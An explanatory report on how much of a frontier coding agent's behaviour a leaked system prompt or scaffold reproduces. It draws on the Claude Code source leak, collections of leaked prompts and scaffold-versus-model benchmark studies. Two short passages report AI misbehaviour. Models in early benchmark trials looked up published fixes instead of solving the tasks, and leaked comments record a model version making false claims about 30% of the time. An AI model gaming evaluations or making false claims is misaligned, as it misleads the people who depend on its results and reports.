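# What a leaked or copied system prompt or agent scaffold reproduces of a frontier model's behaviour

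## What are a system prompt and an agent scaffold, and what else makes up a frontier AI system?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Almost everyone uses one through a product such as ChatGPT, Claude Code or Codex, which adds text and software to a trained model. The model itself is its weights, the numbers that training produces. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its prompt, tools and memory, and runs it in a loop so that it can act as well as answer. Many writers call the scaffold a harness. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, distinguishes it from the agent, which in the strict sense is the decision-making loop that the model drives, though he admits to using the words loosely.

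Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that researchers commonly evaluate coding agents as models, while companies deploy them as systems. The difference starts to matter when the parts of a system around the model become public. System prompts leak, some developers publish their scaffolds, and the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was released by accident. The model's weights usually stay secret. So a copier may have a lot of text and code from a frontier system, and needs to know which parts of the system they have.

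### The layers, from the weights outward

The central part of a frontier AI system is the model's weights. The model takes in text as tokens (whole numbers that stand for pieces of text) and produces new tokens one at a time. This process, called inference, does not change the weights.

The weights run on serving infrastructure, the provider's machines that hold the model and answer requests over an API, the interface through which other programs reach it. These machines can also supply part of the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, sends instructions, tool definitions and messages to OpenAI's server, which builds the actual prompt from them. The server sets the order of the system message, tools and instructions, and it supplies the content of the system message, so a copy of Codex's code does not include that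 content.

A frontier AI system also includes settings sent with each request, such as reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which affected the API. The first, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut waiting times. Users found the product less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

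When people speak of a leak, they usually mean the system prompt. The second change in Anthropic's account was to this layer. The company added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This shows that a line about style can affect the quality of code, though 3% was the bad result out of a larger set and gives little reason to think that every line of a system prompt matters as much.

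Tool definitions are text too. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, each one has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that lists the permitted inputs. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well a model uses tools. When a request contains tools, the API also adds a system prompt that contains them. Anthropic publishes the template for this prompt, with a placeholder for the formatting instructions. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists the addition as 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 and 675 for Opus 4.7, so the provider adjusts this hidden part from model to model too.

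The scaffold's own code runs the loop and manages context. A model has a context window, the most text it can take in at one step, and a long task will exceed it. Scaffolds therefore use compaction, which shortens the conversation history so that work can continue. Mistakes in managing context look like failings of the model. Anthropic's remaining change was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself.

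The outermost layer is easy to overlook because it appears in a scaffold only as a name or an address. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution for Claude on its own servers, and the scaffold only lists them in the request. Codex now uses an OpenAI service for compaction. The service returns a shortened history that includes an encrypted item, which Bolin describes as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Codex can be pointed at another company's endpoint, but that company would have to build its own compaction service.

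### One small task, step by step

The loop is short enough that Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, fit a complete agent into about 60 lines of Python. The research scaffold mini-SWE-agent follows the same design, and they report scores of up to 74% with it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repair tasks from real software projects.

The minimal agent's system prompt is three sentences long. It gives the model the role of a helpful assistant, specifies that a command goes in a specially marked block in the reply, and names `exit` as the command that ends the work. Suppose the task is to fix an off-by-one error in the catalogue pages of a small shop. Valente (2026) uses this bug in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* to test Ark, his own teaching agent. The file and the model's replies in this example are invented, but the mechanics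 are those of the published code.

The model first receives two messages, the system prompt and the user's request: "Page 1 of the catalogue leaves out the first ten products. Fix it." It returns a sentence of explanation and a marked block containing `grep -n "page" *.py`, a command that searches the program files for the word "page". The model has only produced text, so no command has run yet. The scaffold finds the block by pattern matching, runs the command in a shell with a 30-second limit and captures the output, which includes line 12 of `products.py`, `start = page * size`. With ten products to a page, page 1 starts at position 10, which is the eleventh product because Python counts from 0. The scaffold then adds the model's reply and the shell's output to the list of messages, labelling the output as if the user had sent it.

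At the second step the model receives all four messages, which are its only memory of the first step. It returns `sed -i '12s/page/(page - 1)/' products.py && pytest -q`, which corrects line 12 and runs the project's tests. The scaffold runs the command, the shell prints "3 passed", and the list grows to six messages.

At the third step the model receives those six messages and returns `exit`. The scaffold matches the command to that word and leaves the loop.

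This scaffold never assessed whether the repair worked. It stopped the loop because the model produced one particular word, which the model can do too early. In Valente's trial, Ark finished a different bug fix with every visible test passing, but hidden tests then showed that the repair was only partial. Most scaffolds can also stop without the model signalling that it is done. Ark stops after a fixed number of rounds, or if the model breaks the required reply format and doesn't correct it in the one retry allowed. Lieret and colleagues suggest that the scaffold should be more lenient and send the error back as the next message so that the model can try again.

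Codex runs the same kind of loop with more text in it. It precedes the user's request with the permissions for running commands, any instructions from the user's files, and the current folder and shell. Its base instructions differ by model and are bundled with the program. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

### The next action as a conditional probability

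One expression covers every step of such a loop. The model's next action is a draw from

p(action | prompt, tool definitions, history; weights)

The bar means "given". The conditioning text, which is everything the model receives at that step, comes before the semicolon. The weights come after it and determine how likely each action is given that text. (Settings such as reasoning effort are also conditions, though they are not text.) The scaffold updates the history. If *h* is the history at one step, *a* the action and *o* the tool's output, the next history is C(*h*, *a*, *o*), where C is the context management. In the minimal agent, C only appends *a* and *o* to *h*. In Ark, it keeps the four most recent rounds and a summary of the files, searches and tests so far.

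A leaked system prompt gives a copier most or all of the first condition, depending on what the server adds. Leaked scaffold code can also give them the tool definitions and C. Neither contains any of the weights.

The same conditioning text leads to different actions under different weights because the model computes the probability of each possible next token from both the tokens so far and the weights. An instruction to finish with `exit` makes that word likely at the right moment only if training has produced weights that connect such instructions with that behaviour. Another model given the same instruction may stop before it has run the tests, or keep re-reading files after the work is done. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, when a user's request leaves out a value that a tool requires, Claude Opus is much more likely to ask for it, while Claude Sonnet may fill in a plausible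 guess. Valente found that two small open-weight Qwen models often failed to keep to Ark's reply format or to produce reliable patches, and he replaced them with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, which behaved more stably. He was still developing Ark at the time, so this was not a controlled comparison.

Over a long task such differences compound. Suppose one model keeps to the format in 98% of its steps and another in 90%, and any slip ends the task in failure. If slips are independent, the first model has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of getting through 30 steps, and the second has about a 4% chance. A scaffold that returns errors for correction narrows this gap. The models also diverge because each one wrote much of the history it receives. Even in identical scaffolds, they receive identical text only at the first step, after which each is conditioned on its own earlier choices.

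### Four things a copy might reproduce

People who say that a leak lets anyone "reproduce" a product may mean different things. The most literal meaning is reproducing the text itself, which can be copied exactly. They may also mean the assistant's manner, including its tone, the length of its answers, and when it asks questions or refuses. Others may mean its ability to solve tasks, judged for example by whether a program it repairs works, or the cost and time each task takes.

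Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Anthropic's word limits were meant to change the model's manner, but they reduced its ability. Its switch to medium effort made the model faster with only a slight loss of intelligence in internal tests, but users minded the loss more than they valued the speed.

The scaffold determines only part of what an agent costs to run. The loop sends the whole history again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, then 50 steps send 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 = 1,275,000 tokens, of which only 50,000 are new. Providers avoid most of the repeated work by prompt caching, in which the server reuses its earlier computation as long as the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did. Bolin explains that Codex is carefully designed to keep that beginning unchanged, and anyone who copies the code also copies this design. The saving still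 depends on using a server that caches prompts, and the total cost depends on that server's prices.

### Pass rates, reruns and swaps

Of the four, ability has the most settled measure, the pass rate, which is the share of benchmark tasks that a system solves. Researchers give differences between pass rates in percentage points, and they hold part of the system fixed to find out where a difference comes from. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) sets out the comparisons. A scaffold swap changes the scaffold and keeps the model. A model swap does the reverse, and SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard is in effect a series of model swaps, since it runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. In a rerun, the same model attempts the same tasks again in the same scaffold.

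Reruns are necessary because a model samples its actions from a probability distribution, so its score varies between runs even when the model and scaffold stay the same. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which the scores from ten reruns of one model in one scaffold on SWE-bench Verified spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A three-point gain in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

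The table gives invented pass rates for two models on 100 tasks. Model A belongs to a frontier lab, which built the native scaffold for it. Model B belongs to someone who has copied that scaffold.

| | Plain scaffold | Native scaffold of model A |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% (rerun: 67%) | 78% |
| Model B | 60% | 52% |

Swapping the plain scaffold for the native one raises model A's score by 8 points, more than the 3-point difference between a run and its rerun. The same swap lowers model B's score by 8 points. This is an interaction, meaning that the size or direction of the scaffold's effect depends on the model in it. Without an interaction, model B would have risen to 68%, and anyone who obtained the scaffold would have gained 8 points from it. The average effect over the two models is zero, which describes neither of them. The interaction also appears in the gap between the models,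 which is 10 points in the plain scaffold and 26 in the native one.

Developers expect interactions of this kind. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* says that a working Codex set-up will need few changes for a new Codex model, but recommends more significant ones if the prompt and tools were optimised for a third-party model or for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. The copier in the table has the reverse problem, because the copied prompt and tools were optimised for a model that the copier doesn't have.

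## What has leaked, and how complete is it?

The fullest leak of a frontier lab's scaffold came on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code by mistake. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, in a compressed form that is hard for people to read. Version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed code to the original. VentureBeat reported that the file was 59.8 MB and that Chaofan Shou, an intern at Solayer Labs, had posted the discovery on X by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time. Within hours, copies of the code had spread widely on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

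Trend Micro, a security company, traced the mistake to one line missing from the project's list of files to leave out of the package. Bun, which builds the package, produces source maps by default, and the list did not exclude them. Anthropic called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that no customer data or credentials were involved. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that the release process had a few manual steps and the team had got one of them wrong, according to The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026). *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code had also exposed its original code in February 2025.

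Most of the differences between the reported figures are rounding. The Star gives about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines, Nolan gives roughly 1,900 files and 500,000 lines, and Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) gives nearly 2,000 files. The reports also disagree about when the release happened and where the code was stored. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March, while VentureBeat says it went live on the morning of the 31st. Axios reported that the debugging file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage, whereas Trend Micro describes the code as shipping inside the package. Axios also called the archive the full source code, but Anthropic has confirmed only that the release contained "some internal source code".

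Anthropic then asked GitHub to remove the copies under US copyright law. GitHub applied the request to a network of 8,100 repositories because the network had more than 100 members and Anthropic had alleged that all or most of them infringed equally, according to the notice quoted by Security Point Break (2026). The network included copies of a repository Anthropic had made public. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one developer lost a copy that held only his edit to a set of instructions and no leaked code. Anthropic then withdrew the request for all but one repository and 96 copies, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026). By then it was too late to recall the code. *Inside Claude Code* puts the number of copies at more than 40,000, which may include some outside the network GitHub counted, and researchers were still working from a circulating copy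 in July.

### What the files held

The leaked files contained most of what the previous section described as a scaffold, including prompts and the definitions of more than 40 tools for tasks such as reading files, running commands and fetching web pages. One prompt, for an "undercover mode", instructs the model to leave Anthropic's internal information out of its messages when it contributes to public software projects.

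The leak also included the logic for memory and compaction. A short index called MEMORY.md is always in the context window, and each line of about 150 characters points to a file of notes that the model opens only when needed. Full transcripts stay outside the context window, but the model can search them. VentureBeat found that the model is also instructed to treat its memory as a hint and check it against the actual code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, compaction has three stages. The scaffold first cuts down old tool outputs. When the conversation approaches the limit, the scaffold produces a structured summary of 20,000 tokens. The last stage compresses the entire conversation, then adds back recently used files (up to 5,000 tokens each), current plans and relevant instructions. A competitor could rebuild all of this from the description alone, although the quality of the summary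 depends on the model that writes it.

Claude Code also hands parts of a task to sub-agents, which are further runs of the model with their own tools and instructions. The files showed how a controlling agent assigns their work and permissions. The permission checks included more than 2,500 lines for validating shell commands. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence that applies the user's rules first, then a classifier, and finally asks the user. The classifier is a language model, so someone who copies the permission system gets the code that calls it but has to find another model to do the classifying.

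Much of the press coverage was about features that Anthropic had not released. These included Kairos, an assistant that runs constantly in the background and has a process for tidying its memory while the user is away; Ultraplan, which sends demanding tasks to the cloud; and an on-screen pet called Buddy. Cherny told users that most such experiments are never released and that Anthropic was "on the fence" about Kairos. Comments in the code also recorded that version 8 of a model code-named Capybara made false claims 29–30% of the time, up from 16.7% in version 4. A competitor may find that number useful, but it measures a model the competitor doesn't have.

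Nolan states that the leak did not expose the weights. None of these reports lists server code or training data among the contents, and a program meant to run on a user's computer needs neither. The code shows where the program calls Anthropic's servers. For a feature like Ultraplan, a copier therefore gets the code that sends the request but must build the server side that responds to it.

### What anyone could already read

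Some of this was public before the leak. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) compared the system prompts of three coding agents from February 2026. Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are open source, so their prompts came from public repositories. Claude Code's source was closed, but Mason took the prompt for version 2.1.50 from Anthropic's public npm package. If the program sends the prompt from the user's machine, the package has to contain it in some form.

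| Agent | Lines | Characters | Where Mason got the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,490 | 78,000 | Published package |
| Codex CLI | 298 | 22,000 | Text file in the open repository |
| Gemini CLI | 245 | 27,000 | Assembled from code in the open repository |

The Gemini CLI figures are for the longest version of its prompt, which perhaps no user's model receives. The tool assembles its prompt from sections that depend on which features are on, so no single text exists. Mason wrote a small program to combine the sections with every feature on. What counts as a "complete" prompt often depends on the settings chosen.

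Claude Code's prompt has about five times as many lines as Codex's. Mason attributes the difference to how much each company puts in the prompt rather than in tool definitions, training or the program itself. If that is right, copying the prompt reproduces a different share of each product's behaviour, and the prompt's length is a poor guide to the size of that share.

A copied prompt includes the original's mistakes. Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and hand-labelled 21 cases in which blocks interfered with each other. Four were direct contradictions, all about a to-do list tool. One part of the prompt requires the model to always use the tool, while the instructions for saving and submitting code forbid it. These contradictions don't trigger an error. The model follows one instruction or the other depending on its training, so a different model might choose differently.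 Mason analysed only the text, though, and did not measure what Claude does in such cases.

Claude Code's main prompt was already available before the leak. The leak added the programmers' comments and readable source code for the software around the prompt and for features that Anthropic had switched off.

### Could rivals now build the same product?

Several outlets claimed at the time that competitors could use the leak to build agents like Claude, or come close. VentureBeat made the boldest claim, that the leak "effectively levels the playing field for agentic orchestration" and that competitors could build "Claude-like" agents for a fraction of the research budget. Axios expected every competitor to learn from Anthropic's engineering for free, but didn't expect the leak to ruin Anthropic. Security Point Break relayed the Wall Street Journal's view that outsiders now had a road map for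 copying features without reverse-engineering them.

A more modest version of this claim, that the leak saved competitors time, is easy to accept. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, that people could have learned the same things by reverse engineering but that the leak made it much easier. Axios noted that outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code once. VentureBeat's claim also concerns orchestration, which the scaffold handles. None of the reports tested whether an agent built this way would perform like Claude Code.

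The nearest thing to a test is Claw Code. According to Claw Times, Sigrid Jin, a student developer, began it at 4 a.m. on the day of the leak and had ported the core features to Python before sunrise. Jin used a workflow tool that runs on OpenAI's Codex, so a rival's coding agent did much of the porting. Jin (instructkr on GitHub) calls the result a "clean-room" rewrite that captures the architecture and copies no proprietary source. That term usually means that the people writing the new code have not seen the original. By Jin's own account, the session started with a reading of the original's structure, so the label is open to dispute.

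The project became very popular, but sources disagree on the numbers. Claw Times found figures of 50,000 and 100,000 stars in the project's own description, and gave a third number in its headline. Futurism wrote that GitHub users had forked (copied) it almost 100,000 times. Barbaste and colleagues give about the same number for stars, which are closer to bookmarks, so Futurism may have confused the two. These numbers measure interest in the project, not how complete it was. Jin described the early version as a basic foundation, and a second port, to the programming language Rust, was still in progress.

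A search of research preprints found no benchmark of Claw Code with any model. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tests seven scaffolds, including OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and nanobot, but not Claw Code. *Harness-Bench* (2026) runs the original Claude Code with other companies' models, but doesn't test the Claw Code rewrite. Until someone runs Claw Code and Claude Code on the same tasks with the same model, there is no good evidence on how much of the original's performance the rewrite reproduces.

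### 407 prompts from 62 vendors

Whole scaffolds rarely leak, but system prompts leak often enough that volunteers keep large public collections of them. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) merged four of these collections between 17 June and 11 July 2026. They removed material such as bare tool definitions, which left 407 files from 62 vendors, or about 370 documents if near-duplicates are counted once. Chat assistants account for 155 of the files and coding agents for 108.

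They split each prompt into blocks of roughly a paragraph and used a simple program to assign each block to the category whose typical words it matched best. About 58% of the words fell under tools and protocols, which covers what tools exist, when to call them and in what format. Formatting and style took 12.4%, memory and context 7.4%, safety policy 5.4%, and the assistant's identity or persona only 2.9%. In coding agents, tools and protocols took more than 80%. A count of the most strongly worded instructions, lines with words like NEVER or CRITICAL, gave a similar result, with 639 about tools and 56 about harmful content.

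The classifier is rough, as Patsakis and colleagues acknowledge. They checked 48 blocks, six from each category, and found 35 correctly assigned, a precision of 73%. Only four of the six tool blocks and four of the six safety blocks were correct. The reference labels also came from an automatic keyword check, so no person independently confirmed them. Still, the main finding can tolerate some error. If a third of the tool text belonged elsewhere, the tool share would fall to about 39%. Even if all of that text were really safety policy, the safety share would rise only to about 25%.

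Most of a typical leaked prompt, then, is instructions for using a particular set of tools, so someone who copies the prompt without those tools can't use most of it.

Authenticity is a harder problem. Only 31 of the 407 files are official, all of them prompts that Anthropic publishes in its release notes. The other 376 are leaked or reconstructed, and Patsakis and colleagues could not verify that they are accurate, complete or correctly dated. An independent second copy would help authenticate a text, but 341 files have no near-duplicate in another collection.

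For five Claude models, a published prompt could be compared with a leaked one. The measure used was containment, the share of five-word sequences in the published text that also appear word for word in the leaked file.

| Model | Containment | Leaked prompt (words) | Published prompt (words) | Leaked ÷ published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 94% | 24,784 | 3,344 | 7.4 |
| Fable 5 | 88% | 17,501 | 2,677 | 6.5 |
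| Opus 4.6 | 86% | 14,190 | 2,819 | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 76% | 21,177 | 3,678 | 5.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 23,425 | 2,882 | 8.1 |

On average, the leaked prompt is 6.6 times as long as the published one. Safety policy makes up 34.5% of the published prompts and 8.9% of the leaked ones, while tools and protocols go from 17.1% to 57.2%. The leaked prompts still contain more safety text. Multiplying the average shares by the average lengths gives roughly 1,800 words of safety policy in a leaked prompt and 1,100 in a published one. Its share is smaller mainly because the leaked prompts also have about 11,000 more words about tools.

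Containment of 76% or more in four of the five pairs is fairly good evidence that these leaked files include the real published core. It is weaker evidence that the rest is genuine, because anyone assembling a "leaked" prompt could have pasted in the published text from Anthropic's website. The roughly 17,000 additional words have no official text to compare them with, and a copier would most want that part to be genuine. Sonnet 4.6, at 38%, shows that a leaked file can differ greatly from the official text with the same name. It might come from another date or product, or be someone's reconstruction.

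The comparison also covers only one company, because the collections hold no similar archive from any other vendor. It is limited to the text of the prompts, and Patsakis and colleagues leave open whether the differences between prompts change how the products behave.

### Who has copied whom

The same collections show some copying. Patsakis and colleagues took 95 long prompts, one for each vendor and type of product, and looked for shared five-word runs. The largest overlap was between two coding agents, Cline and RooCode: 54% of the runs in RooCode's prompt also occur in Cline's. This is unsurprising because RooCode is an openly declared fork of Cline. Tencent's CodeBuddy comes next at 50%, and its introductory sentence is the same as Cline's apart from the name. A common source text is the only likely explanation. Because Cline is open source, this clearest case of shared wording between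 companies did not require a leak.

The prompts of Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser and Perplexity's browser assistant overlap by 40%. Both set out their defences against malicious web pages in the same order, with similar lists of examples. Patsakis and colleagues call this a close paraphrase but don't claim to know whether one company borrowed from the other or both followed a common convention.

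More often the prompts are alike in meaning but share almost no wording. Patsakis and colleagues used a small language model to score similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI scored 0.871, with a literal overlap of 0.002. Devin and Amp, two other coding agents, scored 0.915, with an overlap of 0.014. Products that do the same job need similar instructions, so a high score for meaning is weak evidence of copying. It does suggest that a competent competitor can write most of a coding agent's prompt without seeing anyone else's.

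Source code gives a clearer record of imitation. Barbaste and colleagues studied the code of eleven scaffolds, including the copy of Claude Code that circulated after the leak. They had examined eight of them in April 2026 and compared those versions with the July ones. Most of the similarities looked like independent discoveries in April, but by July many could be traced to another scaffold. Codex had adopted the names of Claude Code's hooks (points at which users can attach their own commands) word for word, and could import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands, an open-source agent, had adopted Claude Code's plug-in format. The programmers of another agent, Hermes, credit particular features to OpenCode, Codex and others in their code comments.

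Features spread quickly in those ninety days. The number of systems that load tool definitions only when the model needs them rose from one to three. Planning modes in which the agent may read but not change files went from two of the four scaffolds built by model developers to all four.

Much of what the others copied was never secret. Users write hooks, plug-ins and settings files themselves, so the formats have to be public, and a competitor has an obvious reason to support them because customers can then switch without redoing their work. The leak, which happened just before the period began, may have helped with less visible features, such as Claude Code's way of dividing its prompt for caching, which OpenHands also adopted. Barbaste and colleagues don't attribute the copying to the leak, and their study can't separate its influence from that of public information.

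A scaffold can also imitate another one to gain access to the real model. Pi, a small open-source scaffold, can identify itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code so that users can run it on their Claude subscriptions.

### How fast a copy goes stale

The leaked Claude Code source was version 2.1.88, and by July 2026 Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206. Barbaste and colleagues call their analysis of Claude Code the least reproducible part of their study because the program has since "evolved considerably". Other scaffolds also changed quickly. Codex grew from 621,000 lines of code to about 1.12 million in one quarter, and Mistral's coding agent grew by 77%.

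Prompts change more slowly than that, at least the ones with reliable dates. Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words between consecutive published Claude Sonnet prompts and 1,424 between Opus prompts, counting each replaced word twice. The published prompts that Patsakis and colleagues compared are only about 3,000 words long, so a copy can be noticeably out of date after a single release. In a series of leaked Claude prompts, about 15,000 words changed between versions, more than ten times as many. Patsakis and colleagues attribute this mainly to instability in the leaked record. Some of the change may be real, since leaked prompts include tool text that Anthropic doesn't publish and could well change more often. Without dated originals, a copier can't tell whether the product changed or someone captured the prompt differently.

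Prompts also contain details that go out of date, such as dates, web addresses and model names. The leaked prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent is 34,900 words long and mentions models by name 753 times, using only 15 different names. Anyone who uses that prompt with another model has to find and change every mention.

Barbaste and colleagues found that counts of a scaffold's tools and features went out of date within weeks, while the basic structure of the loop and its subsystems stayed the same across both editions of their study. An old leaked copy is therefore still mostly useful for learning how to design an agent, but anyone who wants to keep matching the current product has to keep getting new copies.

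That is becoming harder. Google announced in May 2026 that Antigravity CLI, whose source is closed, would replace Gemini CLI, one of the open scaffolds that Mason could read directly. Developers are also moving instructions out of the files that users download. When Bolin described Codex, its base instructions for each model came bundled with the program, but by July OpenAI was delivering them from its servers, and it can now change them on the day it releases a model without issuing a new version of Codex. Some of Codex's newest prompts have also dropped rules, such as the one against saving changes to a project's history unasked, because settings in the software now enforce them, so even an accurate copy of such a prompt would lack those rules.

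## Does a frontier lab's scaffold make another model perform like the lab's own?

Other companies' models don't perform like Anthropic's even when they run in Claude Code. Claude Code can run these models, so researchers could test them in the original scaffold without waiting for a rewrite. Having the original in working order is close to a best case for a copier.

In the most careful comparison, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source coding agent OpenCode on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their hard set has the 45 tasks that annotators rated at an hour or more of work. Four of the models also attempted 447 easier tasks. The agents had no internet access because, in early trials, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts.

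The table gives the number of hard tasks solved in each run, with commas between runs. Each run is out of 45 tasks, or fewer where a fault in the test set-up lost a task.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 27, 27 | 21, 20 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 21, 24 | 26, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21, 23 | 19 | 22 |
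| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 18, 18 | 20, 18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 of 43, 20 | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 11, 11 | 15, 13 |

In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the tasks and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, solved 10 or 11, a gap of about 26 tasks, or 57 percentage points. Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent, solving 37 tasks, although that scaffold sends only 800 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions at every step, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code. Qwen3.6 solved three or four more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, but that difference could be chance.

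Qwen3.6 is the weakest model in the table, so it shows the largest gap. The best of the other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solved 24 tasks in Claude Code and 27 in OpenCode, which is still nine short of Opus 5.5's worst run. The models are closer together on the larger set, where Opus 5.5 solved 94% of tasks in Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 83 or 84% and Qwen3.6 70%. A copy can therefore look fairly close to the original on routine work but be far worse on difficult tasks.

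Liu and Han used versions 2.1.259 to 2.1.280 of Claude Code, all later than the leaked 2.1.88. They also ran an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, in release 1.0.100 from September 2025, where it solved 34 of the hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in version 2.1.263. The leaked version falls between those two releases, so its age probably doesn't handicap a strong model much, though 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate loss. Opus 5 solved 36 and 37 tasks without the newer release's file-editing tools, and 34 without its shell, so a strong model can evidently do without quite a lot of the scaffold.

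### Scaffold swaps against reruns

Most earlier comparisons ran each combination of model and scaffold only once. Liu and Han reran all seven models, five of them in all three scaffolds, and counted the tasks that a model solved in one run but not the other.

On the hard set, running Claude Code again changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, or about six in 45. Replacing Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent also changed 13%, while replacing the model changed 26%, or about twelve in 45. Total scores differ less because some tasks go from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, and these changes mostly cancel out.

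The agents' behaviour fits this pattern. Liu and Han compared the sets of source files that agents edited in two attempts at the same task, scoring identical sets as 1. The score was 0.80 when they reran the same model and scaffold, 0.79 when they changed the scaffold and 0.74 when they changed the model. The differences are small because most of these repairs require changing a single file, but only the change of model made the agents detectably more likely to edit different files.

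They also used the two Qwen models to look for tasks that reliably suit one scaffold. In 12 cases, exactly one of a pair of scaffolds succeeded on a task in each of the two runs. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared the two Qwen models on the same scaffold, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 cases. With so few cases, even 10 of 15 could be chance.

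The larger set puts tighter limits on the difference between scaffolds. Four models and three pairs of scaffolds give twelve comparisons, and in eight of them the 90% interval rules out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, and the interval rules out a difference of more than 2. But most of the intervals for individual models still allow a difference of 2 points or more.

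The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show that a single run can mislead. In its first run on the larger set, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference when that run is taken alone. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han also tested the same model on other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, no two scaffolds differed by more than 2 points, allowing for error. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code ranked first in one run and last in the next.

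### When another company's scaffold helps or hurts

Some differences between scaffolds were too large to attribute to chance. Qwen3.8-27B solved 70% of the larger set in OpenCode, but 78% in Claude Code and 79% in mini-SWE-agent. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When Qwen reached that limit in the middle of its reasoning, Claude Code prompted it to continue, while OpenCode ended the attempt. OpenCode ended 34 attempts this way, and 33 of them failed.

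This looks like the kind of small trick that a copier would want from Claude Code. Liu and Han tested it by adding Claude Code's "continue" prompt to OpenCode word for word and rerunning the 41 tasks that had failed this way, with and without the prompt. The pass rate was 63% with the prompt and 59% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The prompt also had few chances to help, because Qwen needed it in only 15% of the new attempts. A much higher length limit did somewhat better in a separate test on 73 tasks, raising the number of passes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

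OpenCode can also be the better scaffold. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, with a 90% interval of 7 to 23. On the larger set, the model's scores with the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider view of how other companies' models perform in Claude Code. It tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. Almost every pairing of model and scaffold attempted each task nine times, across three levels of reasoning effort. The table compares eight models' pass rates in Claude Code with their average pass rates in the other scaffolds.

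| Model | Claude Code | Average of other scaffolds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0% | 61.6% | +1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.6% | 47.3% | −1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% | 64.3% | −8.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 63.5% | −10.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.1% | 59.9% | −5.8 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 38.1% | 49.7% | −11.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.8% | 38.3% | +5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 39.2% | 34.4% | +4.8 |

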